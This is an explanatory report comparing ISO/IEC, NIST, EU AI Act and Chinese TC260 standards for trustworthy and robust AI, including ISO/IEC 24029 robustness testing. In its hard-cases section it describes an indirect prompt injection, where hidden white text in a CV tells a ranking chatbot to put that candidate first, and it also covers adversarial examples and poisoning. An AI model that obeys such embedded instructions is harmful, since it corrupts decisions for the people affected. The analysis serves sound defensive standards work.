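# Standards for trustworthy and robust AI: ISO, the United States, the European Union and China compared

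## How a technical standard is made and becomes binding

A technical standard is a published document of agreed requirements, methods or definitions. For example, standards set the dimensions of shipping containers and the way laboratories test helmets. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and the main international committee for them dates from 2017. Its documents cover topics such as vocabulary, data quality, risk management and robustness, which is the ability of an AI system to maintain its level of performance when its inputs or circumstances change.

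A standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) state in their 2021 drafting rules that a document "does not in itself impose any obligation upon anyone to follow it". The rules also forbid drafters to write legal or contractual duties into the text. Anyone who must show that a system meets a standard therefore needs to know both its requirements and who can enforce them.

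Many of the systems in question are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. An automatic training procedure sets the weights, adjusting them over many examples until the network gives the right answer (say, "stop sign") for most of the photographs in its training set. This produces millions or billions of numbers but no list of rules that engineers can read, so they learn how the network behaves mostly by trying it.

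A perturbation is a defined change to an input or condition, such as noise, bad weather or a typing error, that engineers use to test robustness. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. For example, an attacker might shift the colours in a photograph of a stop sign by amounts too small for a person to see, so that the network classifies it as a speed limit sign. Testing with random noise samples only a few of the possible small changes to a picture, whereas an attacker searches for the one most likely to cause an error, so a network can do well against noise and still fail against an attack of the same size.

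### Who writes the standards

Countries belong to ISO and IEC through national bodies, such as ANSI for the United States, BSI for the United Kingdom and SAC for China. The two organisations share a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes the AI standards. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), the joint committee proposed SC 42, which first met in April 2018. ANSI runs the subcommittee's secretariat. In November 2024 the heads of its five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, so American and Chinese experts were drafting in the same committee. Outside organisations can join as liaisons, which may comment and propose new work but cannot vote. ISO lists the European Commission, the OECD and Consumers International among them.

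Europe has three recognised standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021, according to the European Commission. It adopts SC 42's standards where they fit. Its remit also includes writing its own where European law or European needs call for something else, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*.

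ANSI holds the American vote at ISO. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, described its role in 2024 as federal coordinator, which involves tracking standards projects, helping to align the positions of agencies and industry, and sending people to take part in the drafting. It also publishes guidance under its own name.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, drafts many of the texts that matter for AI. The newsletter article *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) explains how they rank. SAC issues mandatory national standards (GB) and recommended ones (GB/T). TC260 also releases its own technical documents, which often serve as a stopgap until a national standard exists. Standards are generally voluntary, but Chinese law makes GB standards binding from the start.

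In July 2026, both SC 42 and JTC 21 had more standards in development than published. Luxembourg's standards body, in Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), counted 44 published SC 42 standards and 48 in development, and 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development.

### From proposal to publication

ISO and IEC develop a standard in six stages, set out in the first rulebook that the two organisations fully share (ISO/IEC, 2026). Countries that have signed up to work and vote in the committee are called "participating members"; others only observe.

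| Stage | Text | What it takes to move on | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members voting; at least four or five of them must also supply experts | 12-week ballot, 8 at the shortest |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Consensus in the working group | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | Consensus of participating members, in the chair's judgement | 8 to 16 weeks for comments |
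| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | Two-thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12-week ballot |
| Approval | Final draft | The same majorities as at enquiry | 6-week ballot |
| Publication | International Standard | Correction of errors | Within 6 weeks |

Consensus here means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. It does not require unanimity. The committee's leaders decide whether opposition counts as sustained. They must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed. Opponents have no veto, but they can appeal.

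The limit on negative votes can block a draft that meets the two-thirds rule. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 21 for and 9 against. The draft has 70 per cent support but fails, because 9 is more than a quarter of 30. Observing countries can also vote at the enquiry and approval stages. If ten of them vote in favour, the opponents' share drops to 9 in 40 and the same draft passes. Abstentions do not count, nor do negative votes submitted without technical reasons.

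The usual ballots and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks, excluding the time spent drafting and answering comments. The process can be shorter, because a chair can skip the committee stage and a draft that needs no technical changes after enquiry goes straight to publication. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically, unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year. A first edition may stand for up to five years before the committee has to review it. ISO/IEC 22989, the standard for AI vocabulary, came out in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

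European standards follow a similar path, but those written for the EU's AI Act have a political step at each end. *Standard Setting*, on the site artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the stages: the Commission formally requests the standards; the standards organisations draft them, hold an enquiry, vote and publish; and the Commission assesses the result and decides whether to publish a reference to it. Commission officials sit in on JTC 21's meetings but do not draft. Most European standards start without a Commission request. CEN and CENELEC's *European Standardization* reports that the Commission and the EFTA trade group request around 30 per cent of them.

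The enquiry is open to more people than the ISO ballot. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any stakeholder in a member country can comment on a draft, even without belonging to the national standards organisation. Countries are free to decide whether to adopt an ISO standard, but all 34 member countries of CEN and CENELEC must adopt a European Standard as their national one and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

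Standard-setting involves a trade-off between openness and speed. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted what they called exceptional measures to have the key AI standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of experienced experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. In July 2026 Luxembourg still listed the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and human oversight as under development.

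China's standard on the security of generative AI services shows how TC260 develops a standard. According to Geopolitechs, a drafting group began work in June 2023 and took a preliminary draft to expert reviewers that August and September. In March 2024 TC260 released a technical document on the same subject, which companies could use immediately. The draft national standard incorporated most of that document, and in May a TC260 working group agreed to open the draft to public comment until 22 July.

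### Which documents a system can fail

ISO and IEC publish several kinds of document under similar-looking numbers, and only some of them contain requirements that a system or company could fail to meet. The drafting rules define a requirement as an objectively verifiable criterion that anyone claiming to conform must meet without deviation. The documents use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a company can ignore every recommendation and still conform.

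A technical report (TR in the number) contains information, for instance on the state of the art, but no requirements or recommendations. A simple majority of the participating members who vote can approve it for publication. Because a technical report sets no requirements, a supplier's claim to "comply with" one is meaningless.

A technical specification (TS) may contain requirements. Committees use it when the subject is still developing or when they cannot reach the agreement needed for a full standard. Two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve it. Two competing specifications on the same subject may exist, so conformity to one may mean little to a buyer who prefers the other.

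A full International Standard has been through the whole procedure in the table. It may contain requirements, but some full standards consist of definitions or guidance. In the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, the first part is a technical report and the second is a full standard.

A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, not how its products perform. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is the main example. A company can fail its requirements, for instance by having no process for assessing risks. But ISO and IEC do not allow such standards to include product specifications, test methods or performance levels. Even after a thorough audit, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore cannot show that a particular model reaches a given accuracy or withstands a given attack.

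Luxembourg's count includes reports and specifications as well as full standards. Of the five published JTC 21 documents it singles out as major, three are technical reports. Of the other two, one covers the competence of AI ethicists and the other covers quality management at companies subject to the AI Act. Judging by their titles, none of the five sets a performance level that an AI system must reach.

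The drafting rules, as well as slow committees, make it hard to write a standard for robustness. Every requirement must be verifiable, so phrases like "sufficiently strong" are banned. Requirements should preferably specify performance rather than design. A standard for tables, for example, should state the load a table must bear, not whether it has four wooden legs or three steel ones. Drafters may set a requirement for a product's stability or reliability only if a known test can verify it in a reasonably short time. "The system shall be robust" breaks these rules. A usable requirement has to name the perturbation, the test and the threshold that the measured result must reach or stay under.

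Committees do not always have to set a numerical threshold. For complex products, the rules suggest that a standard require the supplier to measure and declare performance by a stated method, without fixing a minimum, although this is not acceptable for health and safety requirements. The Chinese texts on generative AI show a similar change. In a March 2024 document, TC260 told providers to suspend service to a user who entered illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the draft standard of May 2024, as Geopolitechs reports, providers need only set and publish a rule for suspending users, with no count specified. An inspector can still check that the rule exists, but can no longer fail a provider for missing a national threshold.

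### How a voluntary text gains force

There are four common routes, and a single standard can travel along more than one.

1. A law can cite the standard. Under the EU's AI Act, a provider that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) can gain a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites it, which leaves the authorities to prove that the system breaks the law.
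2. A government can demand the standard as a buyer. A ministry that wants software to sort benefit claims could, for example, accept bids only from companies with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.
3. A regulator can use the standard as its yardstick in a licensing or filing procedure. In China, authorities that handle the filing of a generative AI service can turn to TC260's texts to judge its security, even where those texts are only recommended.
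4. A contract can incorporate the standard, or a court can use it to judge liability. A hospital could write a robustness test into its contract for a diagnostic system and claim damages if the system fails, and a judge in a negligence case could ask whether the maker had followed the accepted standard.

The routes differ in how much choice they leave companies. A European provider can prove compliance without using the harmonised standard, though this takes more work, and a supplier can decline to bid for a tender. A company that needs a regulator's acceptance before it can open to the public has much less choice, so a standard recommended in a filing procedure may constrain companies more in practice than a harmonised standard cited in law.

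### Who does the checking

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) sorts it by who carries it out. In first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. An assessment is still first-party if the maker hires a consultant and controls the work. In second-party assessment, the checker has a user's interest in the product. ISO and IEC count customers, government purchasing offices, consumer groups and regulators as second parties. In third-party assessment, the checker is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. Certification is a third party's written assurance that the requirements are met.

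ISO does not issue certifications. Independent certification bodies do, and they usually charge the company they examine. Accreditation provides a check on these bodies, in which a further body formally recognises that the certifier works according to international standards. It is independent evidence that the certifier is competent, but it does not reassess the product. Accreditation is optional. ISO advises customers to look for it, but notes that a certifier without accreditation is not necessarily a bad one. Accreditation bodies cooperate across borders through Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which has taken over the roles of two older associations, the IAF and ILAC.

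The rules that certifiers need for AI are only partly in place. In 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit AI management systems. Its framework for schemes that assess AI systems themselves, ISO/IEC 42007, was still in development in July 2026. For now, an accredited AI certificate is likely to cover how a company organises its work, so buyers should ask separately for test results on the model.

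## Defining trustworthiness and robustness

A buyer has to decide what test results should show before asking for them. A supplier who calls a speech recogniser "robust" may mean that it copes with background noise, with a dialect its engineers never recorded, or with someone trying to trick it. The main texts on the subject differ enough that a system can satisfy one but not another.

ISO and IEC spread their definitions over four documents: ISO/IEC TR 24028, an overview of trustworthiness in AI; ISO/IEC TS 5723, a trustworthiness vocabulary; ISO/IEC 22989, the AI vocabulary; and ISO/IEC 25059, a model that divides the quality of an AI system into named parts. NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. In the EU, the key text is Article 15 of the AI Act, which applies to high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants. In China, TC260 publishes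 a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. The catalogue's first edition, *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), describes what can go wrong without robustness but does not define the term.

| Text | Term | Decisive words |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 (2020) and TS 5723 (2022) | Trustworthiness | Meeting stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way" |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) | Robustness | Maintaining the level of performance "under any circumstances" |
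| ISO/IEC TS 5723 (2022) | Robustness | Maintaining it "under a variety of circumstances" |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Robustness | Maintaining "functional correctness" under any circumstances |
| NIST framework (2023) | Trustworthiness | Seven characteristics, with robustness inside "valid and reliable" |
| AI Act, Article 15(1) (2024) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | "An appropriate level" of each, and consistent performance throughout the lifecycle |
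| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Robustness | "As resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Cybersecurity | Resilience against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to alter use, outputs or performance |
| TC260 framework 1.0 (2024) | Risks of robustness | "Complex and changing operational environments or malicious interference" |

The edition year matters, particularly for the Chinese framework. ILNAS's *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25059, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, a draft European cybersecurity standard of May 2026, still cites the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 22989. TC260, by contrast, has released a new framework every September, so a supplier that claims to follow "the TC260 framework" could mean any of three documents. Version 3.0 came out on 14 September 2026,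 according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

### Trustworthiness

The ISO definition requires a trustworthy system to meet its stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. A diagnostic system may make very few mistakes, but it is not trustworthy in this sense if its maker lets nobody check the error rate. The definition leaves open which stakeholders count and what happens when they disagree. For example, a landlord who buys software to screen tenants expects it to predict who will stop paying rent, while an applicant expects it not to reject people because of their postcode. An auditor could check both expectations, but the software might meet the landlord's by rejecting people because of their postcode. A supplier's claim that its system is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless the supplier states whose expectations it tested.

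NIST lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. It treats robustness as part of being valid and reliable. Unlike the ISO definitions, NIST's guidance also says that a system should perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings. A system that keeps its average accuracy in a new setting but makes more dangerous mistakes there would meet the ISO/IEC 22989 definition but do badly under NIST's guidance.

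Companies that sell in several markets can use NIST's crosswalks, which match its characteristics of trustworthy AI to the terms used in other documents. NIST's first crosswalk to European law was based on the proposed AI Act, so a company relying on it has to check each entry against the law that the EU adopted in 2024.

TC260 came to trustworthiness later and gives it a different emphasis. None of the four governance principles in its first framework is about trustworthiness. The second edition added an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer (2025) point out in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the first of these is human control, under which people should "retain the final decision-making authority". The same edition suggests circuit breakers and one-click controls for extreme situations. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026)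 keeps an appendix on trustworthy AI and has a fifth governance principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control.

Official Chinese statements make the same pairing. The announcement of the second edition, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, uses the phrase "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" AI. NIST's seven headings do not include human control, and the AI Act covers human oversight in Article 14, separately from robustness. Evidence that covers NIST's list may therefore do little to show whether an operator can stop the system. Sheehan and Singer note that the Chinese framework is not binding, but they expect China to turn it into binding technical standards and regulatory tools faster than the United States would with NIST's.

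### Robustness, accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is how often a system gets the right answer. A system that is often wrong can still be robust. Suppose one network reads 60 per cent of road signs correctly in clear weather and 59 per cent in fog, while another reads 95 per cent in clear weather and 80 per cent in fog. The first loses one percentage point and the second loses fifteen, so by that measure the first is more robust. Drivers would still prefer the second because it reads more signs correctly even in fog, so a robustness figure should be reported together with the ordinary accuracy figure.

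ISO defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. ISO/IEC 25059 classifies robustness as a sub-characteristic of reliability. This is slightly odd, because robustness, which covers "any circumstances", is broader than reliability, which covers only specified conditions. It is probably sensible to read a supplier's reliability claim as covering the conditions the supplier has listed, and its robustness claim as covering what happens when those conditions become unusual or stop holding.

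No system can literally meet a standard of "any circumstances". A speech recogniser, for example, cannot transcribe a recording that contains only static. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, a standard on statistical tests of neural networks, makes the phrase workable by starting from the domain of use, the range of inputs and conditions for which a system is intended (ISO/IEC, 2025). In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions inside that range, such as outliers and rare events, while out-of-domain robustness concerns how the system behaves outside the range or when the mix of inputs changes. An organisation that assesses robustness under the draft must write down the domain and which kind of robustness it is assessing. If the test method needs it, the organisation must also specify how the system should behave when a perturbation occurs.

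"Maintaining performance" does not always mean giving the same answer. The draft gives two examples from software that judges whether texts are positive or negative. If a tester swaps two neighbouring letters to imitate a typing error, the answer should stay the same, which the draft calls stability. If the tester adds a positive phrase at the end, the system's confidence that the text is positive should rise, or at least not fall by more than a set amount, which the draft calls sensitivity. A system that ignored the added phrase would look stable but would be missing part of the text. The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers how to run such tests and where to set the threshold.

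Neither Article 15 of the AI Act nor the list of definitions in Article 3 defines robustness. Article 15 also sets two different standards of effort. "An appropriate level" in paragraph 1 suggests that a provider may stop once the system is good enough for its purpose, whereas "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4 suggests that the provider must keep improving it as far as is feasible. If a system misreads one form in a thousand and the provider knows an expensive way to halve that rate, the text could support either making the improvement or leaving the system as it is. Harmonised standards, including the prEN 18229 series on AI trustworthiness, are supposed to supply the missing detail, but ILNAS still listed that series as under development in November 2025.

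Paragraph 4 also covers feedback loops, which none of the ISO definitions mention. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, the provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs shape its later inputs. For example, police may patrol the districts where software predicts crime, make more arrests there, and feed the arrests back as training data. The software's predictions may then match its own records better and better while becoming less accurate about where crime occurs. The ISO draft requires developers of a system that keeps learning to assess it on both the old and the updated data, which might reveal the drift, but only if the old data did not have the same bias.

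### Where security begins

The texts all treat the difference between natural disturbances, such as fog obscuring a camera's view, and deliberate attempts to fool the camera as important, but they define the boundary between the two differently.

ISO/IEC count resistance to adversarial examples as a kind of in-domain robustness. Article 15(5) of the AI Act lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, together with data poisoning (tampering with the training data), model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components used in training), attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. NIST likewise discusses adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". In 2024, TC260 included "malicious interference" in its entry on robustness and listed adversarial attack as a separate entry.

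A supplier can therefore have an honest robustness report that doesn't cover attacks. If the engineers tested only noise and bad lighting, the report helps show compliance with Article 15(4) but is almost no help with Article 15(5). If they also ran adversarial tests, it may help with both paragraphs, but it would still not cover poisoned training data or stolen models.

Even "adversarial example" has two meanings. The ISO draft defines it as an input with a slight perturbation "designed" to cause an error. CEN-CENELEC define it as an input with a small perturbation that leads to significantly different and unwanted behaviour. Their definition does not mention purpose, though a note adds that adversarial attacks rely on crafting or selecting such inputs. If an accidental scratch on a camera lens made a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the image would be an adversarial example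 under the European definition but not the ISO one. Someone comparing two suppliers' counts of adversarial failures would need to know which definition each supplier used.

### Safety and security in Chinese

Chinese texts pose a further difficulty, because the word *anquan* (安全) can mean either safety or security. In English, safety usually concerns accidents, and security concerns deliberate abuse or sabotage. Translators must choose one each time the word appears, and their choices differ.

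The Standardization Administration of China's May 2024 draft standard on generative AI services has the word "security" in its original English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, instead used "safety" in its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A translator's note explains that CSET chose this word because the draft mainly discusses preventing accidents and unforeseen problems with generative AI. That seems right for much of the text, but the section on the model also requires providers to monitor inputs for injection attacks, backdoors, data theft and adversarial attacks, all of which are deliberate. According to CSET's summary, the draft focuses mainly on keeping AI systems from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Many English readers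 would not think of that as either safety or security.

China Daily (2024) described the first edition of TC260's governance framework as a framework on AI "security", but its article *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) used "safety" for the third. TC260 uses "safety" in the English title. In the English text of the first edition, however, it writes "security" when discussing the nation or the international order, and one heading has "safety and security risks".

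Anyone checking a claim should read the standard's clauses rather than rely on its title. An English-language certificate saying that a chatbot passed an "AI security assessment" under a Chinese standard may be based on tests of what the chatbot writes about politics, how well it withstands hackers, or both.

### Risk to the organisation and risk to people

These texts all connect robustness or security with risk, but who bears the risk varies between them, and sometimes within a single document. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, where the relevant harm is to health, safety and fundamental rights. CEN-CENELEC's cybersecurity draft repeats that definition, but separately defines "cybersecurity risk" as potential loss or disruption caused by an incident. A note in the draft, taken from ISO's information security vocabulary, describes threats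 that exploit weaknesses and "cause harm to an organization".

The two kinds of risk can come apart. Take a hospital that uses AI to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first:

- A thief copies the model. The supplier loses valuable property, but no patient waits longer.
- An attacker alters the ranking of three patients out of ten thousand. The hospital's accounts barely register it, and one of the three may die.
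- The system goes down for a day and staff return to paper forms. This could cost the hospital a good deal while harming few people, provided that the staff still know how to use the forms.

A security team that orders incidents by cost to its employer would put the altered ranking last, although it belongs at the top under the AI Act's definition. The European drafters are aware of the issue. Their introduction mentions harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, and they present the draft as contributing to the wider process of managing an AI system's risks, not as a separate risk management system. Still, a company could take the note about organisations as a reason to reuse its existing security risk register, which may not mention patients.

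NIST's framework covers harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. TC260's covers harm to national security, the public interest, and the rights and interests of individuals and organisations. Its 2025 edition added a category for wider effects on society, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a project that posts a European standards expert in China. The edition also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. A modest program with few users might get a low grade even though a mistake would be devastating for one of them, depending largely on how the graders treat the setting in which it works.

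### Hard cases

The definitions are less clear-cut than they look. The four awkward examples below, three of them from the ISO draft, show the choices that a supplier has to make.

For a speech recogniser built for German as people speak it in Germany, background chatter, a cheap microphone and a damaged audio file are all in-domain problems. So are technical terms borrowed from English, which are unusual but have become part of the language. Austrian German, with its own words and pronunciation, is outside the domain. ISO/IEC add that testing the system on Austrian speakers does not mean it is designed for them, though users can learn from the result what to expect.

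Suppose the speech recogniser gets 5 per cent of words wrong in Hamburg and 15 per cent in Vienna. The supplier can truthfully claim in-domain robustness, because the documented domain excludes Austrian speech. Under the bare definition in ISO/IEC 22989, which covers "any circumstances", the same system has a serious weakness. Its reliability is unaffected, since Austrian speech was not among the given conditions. But the supplier defines the domain, and a narrower domain is easier to pass. A company that sold the recogniser to an Austrian emergency call centre could hardly excuse the errors by citing a domain that excluded nearly all the callers. The buyer should compare the documented domain with the people who will use the system before looking at any score.

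A change in the mix of users is harder to spot, because every input may be ordinary. Suppose the developers tested the recogniser on equal numbers of men and women, but 80 per cent of its actual users are men. If it correctly recognises 90 per cent of men's sentences and 96 per cent of women's, its overall score falls from 93 to 91.2 per cent. The ISO draft treats such a change in observed performance as a robustness concern. It gives the example under out-of-domain robustness, even though both groups belong to the intended domain, and then discusses shifts in the data again in its clause on in-domain assessment. The final standard would be clearer if it covered these shifts in one place.

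If the figures are reversed, so that the system understands men better, the overall score rises to 94.8 per cent and no test based on a drop in performance would detect a problem. Yet the system serves the women who use it exactly as badly as before. This gap would appear in an analysis of performance on parts of the domain, which the draft distinguishes from robustness, and NIST would deal with it under fairness. A supplier who reports only a robustness figure may therefore not disclose how the system performs for the group it serves worst.

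When a speech recogniser detects that it cannot interpret a caller, it may pass the call to a human operator. On a strict reading of ISO/IEC 25059, it has not maintained its performance, because it no longer produces a correct output. The ISO draft allows organisations to achieve robustness through organisational measures, in which case the assessment can focus on whether the system detects the unfamiliar input. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act also refers to technical and organisational measures, and it accepts backup and fail-safe plans.

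The broader view is reasonable, but it changes what has to be proved. Suppose 50 of 1,000 calls are unfamiliar, and the system flags 45 of them along with 95 ordinary calls. The operators then receive 140 calls, about two-thirds of which are false alarms. If they can handle only 60, most of these callers will wait, and the arrangement fails even though the detector caught 90 per cent of the unfamiliar calls. A system that handed over every call would never miss an unfamiliar one, but it would be useless. The evidence therefore has to include the false alarms, the staffing and the time an operator needs to take over.

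Suppose a chatbot ranks job applications, and one applicant hides a line of white text in a CV telling it to put this candidate first. The chatbot follows the instruction. CEN-CENELEC call this indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone "embeds instructions within data" that an AI system later processes, so it falls under cybersecurity and Article 15(5). It is also a failure of robustness in the plain sense of ISO/IEC 22989, because the chatbot ranked candidates properly until it received an unusual document. It fits the ISO notion of an adversarial example less well, because that notion covers slight changes to an input, and the hidden line is a new command.

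The same error can happen without an attacker. A recruiter might leave a comment in the file for a colleague, "put this one at the top of the pile", and the chatbot might follow it as an instruction. Because nobody tried to manipulate the system, Article 15(5) does not apply, leaving only the robustness duty in Article 15(4). A user who types a manipulative instruction directly into the chat window is an intermediate case. The European draft also classifies this as an attack, called direct prompt injection, but a customer with a valid account is not an obvious example of the "unauthorised third parties" in the Act.

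A tester could use the same documents to investigate both failures, but would need to interpret the results differently. If stray comments mislead the chatbot in 1 per cent of cases, an employer might accept that and have a person review the shortlist. But an applicant who discovers wording that works can use it every time and share it with others, so a low average rate is little reassurance. A supplier that wants to cover both paragraphs of Article 15 should report separately how the chatbot handles accidental instructions and deliberate attempts to manipulate it.

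## Measuring the robustness of a neural network with ISO/IEC 24029

ISO/IEC 24029 is the international series on assessing the robustness of neural networks. A team that follows it describes the domain of use, lists the perturbations that may occur there, and chooses a property to check and a method for checking it. The team then sets a threshold, runs the tests, and repeats them once the network is in use. The series explains how to carry out these steps but leaves the choice of threshold to the team.

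ISO/IEC 24029 has three parts. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), surveys the available methods. Statistical methods measure how a network performs on test data, formal methods prove mathematically that it behaves in a certain way, and empirical methods rely on field trials and expert judgement. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) is a full standard on formal methods. Part 3, the December 2025 draft that contains the German speech recogniser, covers statistical methods.

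Part 3 was still a draft in mid-2026. The British version, BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 24029-3* (2026), went out for comment on 2 February, and ISO/IEC closed the vote on the international text on 28 April. Part 3 was not among the final drafts that ISO (2026) circulated in July. The rules described below could still change, so a supplier that claims to follow Part 3 should state which version it used.

Most examples in this section concern a hospital that wants to buy a neural network for reading chest scans. The network outputs either "refer to a specialist" or "no action".

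### Describing the domain and its perturbations

Part 2 requires a domain to have clearly defined attributes. ISO gives the example of a system that captures faces. Each face should measure at least 40 by 40 pixels, and more than 70 per cent of it should typically be visible. Performance gets worse if the view is more than 30 degrees above or 20 degrees below straight on. An engineer can check a photograph against these figures, but couldn't check it against a description such as "ordinary pictures of people". The hospital's supplier would need a similar list, covering scanner models, exposure settings, patients' ages and how far a patient may turn.

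Even a narrow domain contains more inputs than anyone can test. Each pixel of an ordinary colour image has three values, each with 256 levels, so the number of possible 100-by-100-pixel images has more than 72,000 digits. Most of these images look like static, but the number of plausible scans is still enormous. A tester must therefore either test a sample or prove something about many inputs at once.

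The draft of Part 3 describes two ways to find perturbations. Engineers can work from the top down, breaking the domain into conditions such as weather, lighting and road surface for a self-driving car, or from the bottom up, starting with failures recorded in real use. The hospital's supplier could probably think of patient movement and image noise in advance, but might need field data to discover that a cleaning product leaves streaks on the detector.

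ISO/IEC require the developer to identify, document and evaluate the risks to robustness, but only recommend formally describing each perturbation, with its variability and intensity. A supplier could therefore list "rotation" without an angle and still follow the draft, although nobody could repeat the test from that description.

Testers must measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, and also test "meaningful combinations". Ten perturbations can form 45 pairs and more than a thousand combinations in all, so testers have to choose which to test. A buyer should check that the supplier has tested the likely ones, such as a restless patient in an old scanner.

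### Choosing a property

Parts 2 and 3 both describe four properties that a team can check: stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability.

Stability means that the output stays the same when the input changes. ISO recommends it for classification, where the right answer is usually known and should not change. A team can ask a closed question (does the answer stay the same if the scan turns by up to 5 degrees?) or an open one (how far can the scan turn before the answer changes?). Stability is not the same as robustness, because a network that answers "no action" to every scan is perfectly stable but has no medical use.

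Sensitivity is how far the output varies with the input. It suits networks that produce a number, such as an estimate of a tumour's diameter. The estimate should change when the tumour grows, but a little noise should not change it by a centimetre. A sensitivity criterion therefore has to state a limit on the variation. One note in Part 2 seems to reverse the meaning of sensitivity, because it describes a more sensitive network as less likely to change its output when the input changes in an informative way.

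Relevance concerns which inputs influence the answer most. If a network recognises vehicles, a team might check that it relies on the wheels rather than the road behind them. This can expose a network that gets the right answer for a bad reason, such as a label that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans. Experts can disagree about which reasons are acceptable, so ISO suggests agreeing in advance on a way to settle disputes, such as a vote. The draft of Part 3 warns that each analysis is valid for one input only, so generalising from a few scans also spreads the evaluator's bias.

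Reachability applies to a system that acts repeatedly, so that each output affects the next input. ISO/IEC give the example of a network that steers aircraft away from collisions. The tester models how the aircraft and its surroundings respond to each command, then checks whether the system can ever reach a collision. With five possible commands at each of 20 steps, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences. ISO/IEC therefore recommend statistical methods for reachability only where the range of outputs is small enough and the tester can run enough sequences to cover it properly.

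### Five statistical methods

The draft of Part 3 describes five kinds of statistical assessment. Three can produce a pass or a fail.

| Method | What it measures | How the draft uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in performance between normal and perturbed data | Pass if below the threshold |
| Targeted tests | Percentage of test cases that fail | Pass if below the threshold |
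| Statistical reliability engineering | Estimated probability that the network violates a property | Pass if below a critical probability |
| Separability | Estimated lower limit on the smallest perturbation that changes the answer | Comparing models |
| Curvature | How complicated a surface the outputs form | Comparing models |

To find a performance drop, a tester assesses the network in the same way on normal and perturbed data and subtracts one result from the other. The choice of metric can decide the outcome. If 5 in 100 patients need referral to a specialist, a network that always answers "no action" is 95 per cent accurate and shows no drop under noise. Its true positive rate, the share of patients needing referral that it finds, would be zero. Part 1 lists this and many other metrics. For classification, the draft of Part 3 refers testers to ISO/IEC TS 4213, a specification on measuring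 performance. That specification is under revision, and ISO put the revised text to a vote that ran until 20 October 2026.

The two sets of data may come from different sources, but the main difference between them must be the perturbation under study, which is hard to arrange. If the supplier compares scans from a new machine with scans from an old one, and the old machine is used in a ward with sicker patients, the drop in performance will reflect differences in both the machines and the patients.

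A targeted test avoids this problem by changing one thing at a time. The tester might rotate each of 2,000 scans by three degrees and count how often the network's answer changes. No doctor has to label the scans, because the tester compares the network's answers with each other. However, a network that gives the same wrong answer before and after the rotation still passes. For text, ISO/IEC cite CheckList, a method that generates such tests automatically, for example by adding a random web address to the end of a social media post.

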